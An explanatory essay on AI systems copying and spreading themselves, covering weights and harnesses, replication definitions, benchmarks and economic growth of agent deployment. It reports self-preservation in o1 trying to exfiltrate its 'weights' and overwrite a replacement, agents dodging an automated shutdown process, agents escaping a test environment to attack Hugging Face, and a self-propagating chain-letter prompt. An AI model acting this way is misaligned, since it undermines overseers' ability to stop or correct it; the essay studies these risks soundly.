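# Self-Propagating AI: What It Means for AI Systems to Copy and Spread Themselves, and Why It Matters for Control and the Economy

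## The parts of an AI system and what copying one requires

Self-propagating AI is artificial intelligence whose own activity causes more copies of it, or of its instructions, to run. People have always copied software, including AI systems, but experiments have shown that some AI systems can now copy themselves. This raises concerns about control and the economy. Copies that run without anyone's permission may be hard to find and shut down. And if a company can add a worker by starting another copy of a program, the supply of labour depends less on the number of people and more on the number of computer chips.

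Both concerns depend on what a copy consists of. An AI system has several parts that differ enormously in size, and in many systems the largest part is on a machine the user does not access directly.

### Weights, tokens and chips

Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text how to continue any text it receives. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training repeatedly adjusts the weights as the network makes mistakes on examples. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

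A language model processes text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of one. To produce each token, the computer passes the text so far through the network, which takes billions of multiplications, and gets a score for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics, do many of these multiplications at once, and a large model is impractically slow without them.

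Developers state the size of a model in parameters, which are the weights plus a smaller set of other learned numbers. A common format stores each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes (GB). Rounding each parameter to fit in four bits, or half a byte, shrinks the file to about 4 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The table gives both file sizes for larger models, and the time needed to transfer the two-byte version over a connection of one gigabit per second.

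| Parameters | Two bytes each | Four bits each | Transfer time, two-byte file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | about 2 minutes |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | about 19 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | about 4.5 hours |

A 4 GB model file fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. A trillion-parameter model's weights, at two bytes each, would fill the memory of 25 GPUs with 80 GB apiece. The weights have to stay in fast memory while the model runs, and the text it is processing takes up more. Finding a free cluster of that kind is harder than moving the file, which takes an afternoon.

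Copying is still very cheap next to training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The developer pays for training only once, because a second copy of the finished model needs disk space, chips and electricity but no further training. If a developer spends 500 million dollars training a model and makes a million copies, the training cost is 500 dollars per copy.

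"Copy" here means a running instance, which does not always need its own weights file. One server can load the weights once and use them for many conversations or tasks at the same time, each with its own text. Until the server's chips are fully busy, another copy adds very little to the cost of running it.

### The harness and its files

A model alone only turns text into more text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a stateless text-completion engine, which keeps nothing from one call to the next. The harness is the program that supplies what the model lacks. An agent is a model running in a harness and pursuing a task. A standard example is the programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, in which Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

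*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for being a harness. A harness needs a loop that cycles through reasoning, acting and observing. It needs tools that let the model perceive and change something outside itself. It has to manage which text goes into the model and which is left out. And it needs at least one control that works regardless of what the model outputs, such as a limit on steps.

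Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The harness sends the request to the model along with a list of available tools, and the model outputs a request to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the text and calls the model again. This time the model might output a change to one line, then a command to run the tests. The loop continues until the task is done or a limit stops it. An agent that can run commands this way can, in principle, run the command that copies a file.

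The harness adds almost nothing to the amount of data to copy. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses for programming agents, the smallest of which, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines. Its developers report scores on a standard test of software repair in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger, although the comparison is loose because the scores come from different models and dates. At forty characters a line, even a harness of a million lines takes up only about 40 megabytes, one four-hundredth of the size of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

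The text files are smaller still. The harness assembles the model's input, called the prompt, from the user's request, standing instructions and any notes on disk. Many of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined automatically load plain text files with background on a project. Nine support "skill" files, which hold instructions for a particular kind of job, and some agents now write their own. The agent in OpenAI's Codex also maintains a memory that lasts from one session to the next.

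These files may be only a few kilobytes, but they contain the agent's task, its notes and the record of what it has done, which are most of what distinguishes it from another agent that uses the same weights. Someone who copies only the weights gets the model as it left training. The text files are enough to set a different model to work on the same task with the same notes.

### Closed and open-weight models

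Whether anyone can copy the weights depends first on who holds them. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents, and users send text over the internet and receive text back. Programs do this through an application programming interface (API). Bengio and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. A person who uses it doesn't run any of those models on their own computer.

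An agent built on a closed model is therefore split between two places. Its harness and text files may be on a user's laptop while the weights are in a data centre. The agent could copy its harness and files to a second machine, but the new copy would work only with a valid account, and the company can watch the traffic, close the account or withdraw the model. Someone would have to steal the weights for the copy to run without the company.

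An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stress that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot recall an open one. After release, the company can no longer see what people do with the model. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it, and others can train the safeguards away and share the modified model.

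Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence so far that open release makes it worse than closed release does. However, an agent running on open weights doesn't need to steal them or have an account with the developer, so the developer cannot shut it off. They also observe that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run. For those models, hardware is a tighter limit on copying than access to the weights.

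### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine needs to reproduce itself. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture published in 1951, he imagined a reservoir full of floating parts of about a dozen elementary kinds. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes parts of this sort: switches for computing, girders for structure, a muscle-like element for moving things, and others that cut, join and sense. The problem was to design a machine that would assemble an exact copy of itself from the parts in the reservoir.

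There is an obvious difficulty. If the machine carries a complete plan of itself, the plan has to include the plan, which has to include the plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by separating building from copying:

- Machine A reads a description and builds whatever it describes.
- Machine B copies a description without interpreting it.
- Controller C makes A build the new object, then makes B copy the description, inserts the copy into the new object and sets it loose.

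The three together make up D, and a description of D alone is inserted into it. Machine A builds a second D, machine B copies the description, and C joins the two. The result is a full duplicate, and the description never has to contain itself.

The machine thus uses the description in two ways, as instructions to carry out and as a string of symbols to copy. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, treats this dual use as the fundamental feature of the design. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, and the work of B to the duplication of genetic material in a living cell. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out that simpler arrangements can replicate too, but von Neumann wanted machines that could also evolve. If the description covers D plus another device F, the machine builds F along with each copy of itself. An accidental change in the part about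 F alters F but leaves reproduction intact, so later generations inherit the change. A change in the part about D usually prevents further reproduction.

The scheme applies fairly well to AI. The weights and the harness, with their text files, are the description. The host computer does the constructing by loading the files into memory and running them, which produces a running agent. It also does the copying, since every operating system can duplicate a file byte by byte. A person or the model itself can therefore give the command to copy a large model without understanding how its weights produce its behaviour, which nobody can fully explain. Editing the prompt file resembles changing F, because the new copy pursues a different task and can still be copied.

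Von Neumann's machine builds its own constructor from loose parts, but an AI system cannot build a computer. It has to find an existing one with power, enough memory and usually a network connection. In that respect it resembles a virus more than a free-living organism. A virus brings genetic instructions but relies on a cell's machinery to carry them out and copy them, so it can multiply only where there are suitable cells.

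### Worms, botnets and the arithmetic of growth

Software that spreads through other people's computers is much older than language models. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without a person's help. It can use each machine it reaches to reach others.

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices whose operator can send one command to all of them, for instance to flood a website with traffic. The devices' owners often don't notice.

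How fast any such population grows depends on two rates. Let N be the number of running copies, b the rate at which each copy gives rise to new ones, and d the rate at which copies disappear, because someone deletes them, a machine shuts down or a bill goes unpaid. Then

dN/dt = (b − d)N

If the rates b and d are constant and b is larger than d, the population grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2/(b − d), or about 0.693/(b − d).

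Suppose each copy produces a new one about every three days (b = 0.33 per day) and lasts ten days on average (d = 0.10 per day). The difference is a net growth rate of 0.23 per day, so the number of copies doubles about every 3 days. In sixty days it doubles 20 times, and one copy becomes about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576).

The result is very sensitive to the removal rate. If defenders double d to 0.20, the population doubles every 5.3 days and reaches about 2,400 copies in the same 60 days. If they raise d above 0.33, copies disappear faster than new ones start, so the population shrinks even if defenders don't catch every copy at once. The equation also describes an average, and a population that begins with one copy can die out by chance. In the simplest random version of this model, the probability of that is d/b, or about 30 percent with the first set of rates.

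Exponential growth lasts only while there are free hosts. If 50,000 available machines could each run one copy of the model, a population that starts with one copy and doubles every 3 days would fill them in about 47 days. In practice, growth would slow before then, because b falls as unoccupied machines become harder to find. A 4 GB model has many millions of possible hosts, while a trillion-parameter model can run at a useful speed only on an existing GPU cluster.

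## What counts as self-replication and self-propagation

A headline that an AI system "copied itself" may refer to an agent that moved hundreds of gigabytes of weights to another machine, or to one that asked a data centre for a second instance of its own service. Researchers use the phrase both ways too, sometimes in the same paper. Four questions help to tell the cases apart:

- What does the copy contain: the weights, the harness, the prompt and other text files, or only a behaviour?
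- Who starts the copying and carries it out?
- Who supplies and pays for the computing?
- Can an owner stop the copy?

Self-replication means that a system makes a working copy of itself without a person's help. The copy must have everything the original uses to do its work. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, similarly require a copy that is running, has the same functions as the original, and is separate from it, so that it carries on if the original stops. A duplicate file on a disk doesn't count, and neither does a copy that can't copy itself again, because copying is one of the original's functions.

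Self-propagation includes all self-replication and many other cases. The system's own activity must still cause the spread, but a person or another program may do the copying, and what gets copied may be just the system's instructions.

An AI system can count as self-replicating or self-propagating even if a person told it to copy or spread itself. "Autonomous" in this literature usually means that nobody helps with the steps, even if somebody asked for the result. Pan and colleagues told their agents to replicate, and so did Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The latter measured capability, which is what a system can do when told to, and they distinguish it from propensity, which is what a system tends to do without being told.

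Payment and ownership play no part in either definition, but they largely determine how much a copy matters. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, sort agents into four levels of independence:

- At level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and can end the agent by stopping the process.
- At level 2, the agent earns at least what it costs to run, but still depends on a single host.
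- At level 3, it starts new instances elsewhere faster than anyone takes them down, which is the condition b > d in the growth equation.
- At level 4, it can also change its own code and strategy as conditions change.

A developer can also hold copies back by cutting off their money. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which all the copies draw on one wallet that the developer set up, so the developer can withdraw the funds. This doesn't work if each copy has its own wallet.

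### Six hard cases

| Case | What the copy contains | Who does the copying | Who pays | Can an owner stop it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud service starts more copies under load | The whole system | The company's scaling software | The company | Yes | Neither |
| An agent launches sub-agents | The same model with a new prompt | The agent | The agent's user | Yes | Usually neither |
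| A company puts its model before a billion users | Running instances | The company, at users' request | The company and its users | Yes | Self-propagation, so far as the model's own work attracts users |
| An agent installs a different model's weights | Harness and prompt, with other weights | The agent | Whoever owns the new machine | Only if they notice | Self-propagation |
| One model runs across many devices | Nothing new | Nobody | The devices' owners | Depends on who owns the devices | Neither |
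| A prompt makes each reader pass it on | Text | Each model that reads it | Each reader's owner | Each owner can stop only their own | Self-propagation of the prompt |

A cloud service usually has separate software that adds instances when traffic rises, as it would for an online shop. The model has no part in that decision, so this isn't self-replication. It becomes self-replication if the model takes over the job, as it did in an experiment by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They define self-replication strictly, requiring the agent to copy its weights, code and runtime environment onto other machines without human supervision. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the same definition and also tests it with a load-balancing task. But in Zhang and colleagues' version of the task, an agent passed the replication milestone by issuing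 a single command to run more instances of its service on the cluster.

For an open-weight model on that cluster, this is a modest form of self-replication that uses the owner's tools and machines. The closed models ran elsewhere and the agents reached them through an API, so the command copied only the software around the model, not its weights.

Papers disagree about whether creating a sub-agent counts as replication. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, defines replication as an agent creating any other agent, even one with a different function. That definition may suit the registration rule it was written for, but it is misleading as a way to measure a population, because an agent that splits a job among ten helpers for five minutes would seem to have multiplied elevenfold. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count a controller and its internal sub-agents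 as one unit when they act as one system.

In Air and colleagues' runs with open-weight models, one agent broke into a target machine and then launched a sub-agent to install the model there. The sub-agent was a helper, and the copy was the new system that ran on the target. A sub-agent becomes a copy itself once it has the files and access to continue after its parent stops.

When a company releases a model to a billion users, the company is responsible for that initial spread. If people then recommend the model because it does their work well, the model's activity is part of the reason more copies run, and the growth is self-propagation in the widest sense. This sense is broad enough to include a popular spreadsheet program, but it is useful for comparing commercial growth with other kinds of spread. An important difference is that, in commercial growth, the company can still withdraw the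 model.

In the same experiment by Air and colleagues, closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pan and colleagues would not count this as self-replication, because the new system lacks the functions of the old one. Crawley and Tanaka are interested in whether a population grows, so they count any added system that can help add more, including an existing one that an agent recruits. The two positions are compatible, because Claude did not replicate, but its instructions propagated if the new system took over the harness and the task. If that system then copied its own Qwen weights to a third machine, this would be self-replication in the full sense, and Claude would have started a line of Qwen copies.

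A model split across many devices is still one copy. The trillion-parameter model that fills 25 GPUs is one copy, and spreading it over 50 GPUs to make it faster does not add another. For this reason, Crawley and Tanaka count active systems rather than machines. A thousand copies may also share one server, and shutting down that server would stop them all. How hard a population would be to stop therefore depends on how many separate places it runs in as well as how many copies there are.

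The last case is a self-propagating prompt, which works like a chain letter. A piece of text instructs any model that reads it to include the text in its next message, and the model that receives the message does the same. The models were already running, and they need not be the same model. There is no single account that someone could close to stop the prompt from spreading. Air and colleagues treat it as a different threat from models that copy themselves.

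### ARA, self-exfiltration and other neighbouring terms

The most demanding of the established terms is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). It comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, where Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined it by four abilities:

- making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
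- using money or other resources to get more computing power;
- installing its own weights and harness on new systems, and improving itself;
- recognising when a strategy fails and adopting another.

Self-replication is only one part of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The agents that Kinniment and colleagues built in 2023 could complete only the easiest of twelve tasks, most of which were much less demanding than ARA.

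ARA does not require a system to escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be informative if someone leaked or stole the weights, since the system might then already have them. *RepliBench*, a set of tests for autonomous replication from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), does include obtaining the weights, along with deploying onto new computers, persisting there, and acquiring money or computing power. A closed model that could do everything except extract its own weights would therefore meet the ARA threshold but not AISI's. An open-weight model can download its weights. AISI tests the abilities separately and notes that a model could pass every test and still fail to combine the abilities.

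Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights out of its owner's control. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* quotes a rule of thumb from Leike, an alignment researcher, that developers control a model if it is running on their servers. He thinks exfiltration is probably impossible to reverse because backups are easy to make and hard to find. Exfiltration can happen without replication, for example when the weights lie unused on a stranger's disk and no new copy runs. A model can also replicate inside its owner's data centre by starting a second copy there.

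This distinction began to matter in practice in 2026, after OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The post *But have the weights left the server* called on OpenAI to show that no copy had escaped. Some commenters replied that developers usually keep the weights on one computer, run the harness on another, and let the agent execute its commands on a third, so breaking out of the third does not by itself give an agent access to the weights. Another commenter pointed out that the agent might not need the weights, because a copied harness with stolen credentials could keep calling the model on OpenAI's servers.

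METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term applies however the agents came to be running. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* considers company insiders, external hackers and the AI itself as possible causes. A rogue deployment can run entirely on the developer's machines. METR judged that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026, though not highly robust ones.

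Google DeepMind uses the term self-proliferation, which Pan and colleagues describe as a loop in which a system earns revenue, acquires resources, replicates and improves itself, and the larger group then earns more. This is close to ARA, with more emphasis on a growing network of agents. Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, sets a related autonomy threshold. A system reaches it if it can acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain additional copies on rented hardware, even though the hardware's owner could still end the rental.

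The same framework rightly lists the automation of AI research separately from self-replication. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to produce a better version, which is then better at producing the next. This doesn't require more copies, since a company could in principle use only one system at each stage. Self-replication can produce a million copies that are no more capable than the original.

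People often treat self-replication and self-improvement as the same thing. A consensus statement by Yoshua Bengio and others, which Pan and colleagues quote, draws a single red line against systems that "copy or improve" themselves without human approval. The two are connected, because more copies can do more research, and Kinniment and colleagues suggest that a large population outside human control might train more advanced successors. Leike is more sceptical. He argues that an escaped model would need a great many GPUs to compete with the leading developers, so its abilities would probably become outdated. He adds that if the model could improve itself, its original owner could use that skill too. His argument seems strongest for training new models, and weaker for improving a harness or a prompt, which needs hardly any hardware.

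### Levels of replication and persistence in SOCK

A copy that stops when the program that launched it stops is a much smaller problem than one that restarts every night. The *SOCK* benchmark (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, September 2025) therefore grades replication and persistence on separate scales. In the table below, a container is a sealed-off part of a computer that behaves much like a separate machine.

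| Level | Replication | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies a file within its working folder | Ends with the program that started it |
| 1 | Starts a new process on the same machine | Continues in the background |
| 2 | Copies to a neighbouring container or virtual machine | Restarts on a schedule |
| 3 | Copies to a remote machine | Restarts automatically as part of the system |
| 4 | Spreads across a network | Runs in the core of the operating system |
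| 5 | Manages copies across many systems | Persists beneath the operating system or in hardware |

A high level of replication does not imply a high level of persistence, or vice versa. One of the five tasks asks the agent to schedule a program to restart on the same machine, which is level 1 for replication and level 2 for persistence. Another asks it to copy its code into a neighbouring container, where the copy does not need to last, which is level 2 for replication and level 0 for persistence. Eight models attempted all five tasks and succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts. No task goes above level 2 on either scale. Raizada and colleagues also left out acquiring money and computing power, which they consider central to the higher levels of persistence but too complex to simulate.

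Even level 2 requires less than its name suggests, because the agent only has to copy its code or program file. The default settings allow it about 1 GB of disk space and 10 MB of network traffic. The weights of a small compressed model take up 4 GB, which would not fit on that disk and is about 400 times the traffic limit. Two of the tasks accept a harmless command or script in place of the agent. No model moved its weights in these tasks, so success is evidence only of the skill with files and processes that replication requires.

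The overall score is harder to interpret than the levels because it combines success with speed, stealth and thrift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two of the five tasks and tied for the highest score with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but scored lowest.

### When a weak result supports a strong claim

Public claims that AI can copy itself often extrapolate from results like these to a population of AIs that nobody can shut down. In one widely repeated example, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI o1 System Card*, OpenAI describes tests in which its o1 model found memos describing it as misaligned and due for replacement. In 2 percent of cases, o1 tried to exfiltrate its "weights" and overwrite the new model. The files were stand-ins, and OpenAI itself put "weights" in quotation marks. This is some evidence of how o1 tends to act in a staged situation,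 but the tests did not produce a running copy of the model.

Pan and colleagues have a much stronger result: 11 of the 32 systems they tested made complete working copies of themselves. They conclude that AI has crossed a red line and warn of existential risk. However, they gave the agents access to the target device and ran the test in containers on a physical server they controlled. The experiment shows that the systems could copy themselves in full, but not that they could find or pay for computing, or keep it against an owner's wishes. Pan and colleagues reply that acquiring resources is a separate ability, and that people already give agents access to other devices for convenience. That is true, but those devices also have owners who can switch them off.

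Zhang and colleagues report that over half of 21 models showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. In their load-balancing test, "uncontrolled" means that the agent started more instances than the task needed. Qwen2.5-72B did this in all ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in none, although both completed the task every time. This is a useful finding about restraint, but failure here only means a larger cloud bill. In a second test, which comes closer to escape, an automatic process kept shutting down the agent's instances, and some agents set up a separate deployment that the process did not affect. The new deployment was still on the same cluster, under the same owner.

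A population of AI systems could grow beyond anyone's control only if the systems made complete copies of themselves on their own, ran them on computers that no owner could take back, and made them faster than defenders removed them. Evidence that systems meet one of these conditions does not show that they meet the others.

An investigation that looked only for self-exfiltration would miss agents running on a company's own servers with stolen credentials. The company could truthfully report that its weights had never left those servers.

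## Spread through ordinary deployment

Most copies of AI systems run because a company or a customer started them on purpose. Such growth counts as self-propagation only so far as the systems' own work helps to cause it. The argument that AI systems spread themselves in this way has four premises:

- Developers build AI systems for wide adoption.
- Each deployment brings in money or data that helps to pay for the next.
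- The systems' own output helps to bring about further deployment.
- Nobody decides how many copies run in total.

Adoption and revenue drive the growth of most successful products, so the argument depends mainly on what the systems' own output does.

### Adoption and the capacity to run agents

Developers almost certainly want wide adoption. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told investors he expects billions of people to have a personal agent working for them around the clock within five years, according to tportal's *Mark Zuckerberg želi milijarde AI agenata*, a Croatian news report. More than a million companies have adopted Meta's business agents on WhatsApp and Messenger, where many of their customers already are. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

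The most detailed growth figures are for hardware. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how many agents all the AI chips sold so far could run at once. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Capacity grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1, while the chips' peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6 times. Capacity grew faster because newer chips have a lot of fast memory, which is needed to store and read the long record an agent builds up of what it has read and done. In the reference task, each request includes 262,000 tokens that the chip has already processed and only about 1,000 new ones.

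Growth of 4.6 times a year means a doubling time of about five and a half months. That is much slower than the three-day doubling in the earlier example of a spreading population, because factories have to make the chips. The figure also measures how many agents the chips could run, and that capacity may go unused. When Epoch AI checked its estimate against a real model, Nvidia's recent GB300 chip delivered about half the calculated output. If older chips fall short by less than that, true growth was below 4.6 times a year. Epoch AI expects growth to slow regardless, since the GB300 could run eight times as many agents as the older H200, while its successor should run only about 2.2 times as many as the GB300.

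Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the available hardware could run. They use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply, from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiply by the number of agents each chip could run. They estimate tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. These agent estimates are upper bounds, and they count hours of work without regard to its quality.

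Nobody can make a similar count for open-weight models, which run on other people's machines without sending usage data back to their developers. Download totals don't measure use, since one downloaded file may serve thousands of users or sit unused on a disk. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and names running open-weight models as one likely use of the rest.

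### Who pays for the next deployment

The leading developers' revenue has recently grown about fivefold a year, which Li and Bye describe as faster than for any company of their size in history. If that growth continues, revenue will reach an annual rate of roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Meanwhile, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025.

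However, companies pay for much of their new hardware before it brings in revenue. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, fell by 91 percent in a year to 784 million dollars as it built AI infrastructure. Its older advertising business is paying for much of that infrastructure. Li and Bye also calculate that if only a fifth of the new chips' capacity served paying customers at current prices, revenue would be between 2.6 and 5.3 trillion dollars a year, well above the trend.

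Current prices are unlikely to last. The price of a given level of AI performance falls by nearly half every quarter, according to *The price of AI is crashing* in Tom's Hardware. Cheaper agents attract more users, but each agent brings in less revenue. The companies are therefore betting that demand will grow even faster than it has so far. Li and Bye consider a glut of agents possible, in which case owners would switch some of them off.

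Deployment clearly brings in money, but investors and older businesses currently also pay for a good part of the expansion. The evidence that deployment helps by supplying data is weaker. Users' conversations and corrections can help train the next model, but developers publish little about how much they gain from them.

### AI-written code and agents that start agents

The clearest examples of AI contributing to its own deployment come from the companies that make it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. A more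 reliable API makes it easier for other companies to build Claude into their products.

The share of code overstates Claude's share of the work. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also reports large remaining gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals. People still decide which products to build and when to release them.

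Agents add to the number of running copies more directly by starting other agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents around the clock for eight days. The finished prototype starts up on a laptop and includes Claude, so AI-written code put AI into a new product, though one without customers.

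Sub-agents like these usually stop when the job is done, so they add to demand but not to a lasting population. If a thousand of them ran for the whole job, one person's request led to 192,000 hours of agent work. Heavy use of this kind is growing quickly in at least one company. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

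More agents are not always better, however. tportal describes an experiment by NTT Research and Harvard University in which each agent saw only part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of sixteen did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps. We can't infer a general limit from one flag game, and the operating system took far more than sixteen agents, but a customer will stop adding agents once they cost more than they contribute.

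### AI systems that choose AI-made work

People increasingly ask AI systems what to buy, read or study. If those systems favor AI-made work, anyone who wants to be chosen has a reason to use AI. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested for this preference in *AI–AI bias*, using 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and others by language models. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, chose between a human and an AI description of the same item, seeing each pair in both orders.

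A model might choose the AI text simply because it is better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose, without telling them who wrote each text. The table shows how often the models and the people chose GPT-4's text.

| Type of text | Human judges | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% |

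The models chose the AI text more often than people did in all three cases, and the gap was by far the largest for products. The gap for films disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the text. The human comparison is weak because there were only 13 judges, all of them research assistants rather than customers. The models are also old now.

A preference for AI text in general would help every AI company, while a model's preference for its own text would help it against its rivals. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) uses the same data to separate the two. It adjusts for how often all the models chose each writer's text and how often each model chose AI text of any kind. After these adjustments, models chose their own writing an extra 1.9 percentage points of the time on average, with a 95 percent range from −0.8 to 4.6, so the effect could easily be zero. Żatuchin has a stake in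 the answer because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can repeat his calculation from the public data.

Other studies do find that models favour their own work. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI was common, and reports that models favour résumés they generated over equivalent ones by people or other models. A job applicant who knew which model an employer used would then have a reason to use the same one. But the wider evidence is mixed. Żatuchin cites a comparison of 20 models judging answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine were biased against them.

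Comparing answers of equal quality does not show whether a model would choose its own work over a person's better work. That case could be common, because even the newest models often fall short of skilled people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. If a model did favour AI work in such cases, a company that let it choose between an AI and a person for a job would use AI too often.

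AI systems also recommend AI as a field of study, a career and an investment. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked 11 models for their top five answers to each of 100 questions about what to study, which career to pursue, where to invest and what company to start. None of the questions mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75 percent of the lists and was usually first. The wording may have inflated this result, because asking for the "best" or "most promising" options at present tends to bring up AI.

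Their test of salary estimates is harder to dismiss. They gave the models pairs of matching job records and swapped only the titles. An AI-related title raised the estimated salary by about 10 percent, while the AI jobs in those pairs paid 2.7 percent more. If people rely on such estimates, more of them might train for AI work or start AI companies than the facts justify. Trabelsi and colleagues did not test whether users act on the advice.

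Agents already make some choices that bring business to suppliers, such as which outside tool to use for a weather forecast. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested whether empty praise in a tool's listing affects that choice. In two models, the praise raised the share of trials in which the agent picked the tool by about 43 percentage points. A warning in the agent's instructions helped in only one of five models. This shows that suppliers can win business by writing for AI readers, though not that agents favor AI-made tools. AI is good at writing text that such readers choose.

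All of these are controlled tests. They make it plausible that AI systems raise demand for AI, but nobody has measured how much of the actual growth comes from this.

### Who decides the total

The number of running agents results from many separate decisions, and nobody sets a target for the total. Each company decides how many chips to buy, each customer decides how much work to order, and agents decide how many sub-agents to start within the limits their users set.

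A few organisations could still limit this spread. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73 percent of the capacity to run agents in mid-2026, and Google's latest chips about 14 percent. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many more chips anyone can make. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The premise is true of the present, but it does not follow that nobody could decide, because the US government could restrict most of the hardware.

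### The comparison with electricity and spreadsheets

The main objection is that all four premises also fit older technologies. Power companies wanted as many customers as possible and used the income from one network to build the next. Electric motors drove the factories that made more generators. Spreadsheets gave businesses a reason to buy computers, and anyone who received a spreadsheet file needed the program to open it. Nobody decided how much electricity or how many spreadsheets the world should have. But people did all the spreading because they found these technologies useful, and they could have stopped. On this view, the "self" in self-propagation is a figure of speech, and "designed to spread" only means that companies designed a product to sell.

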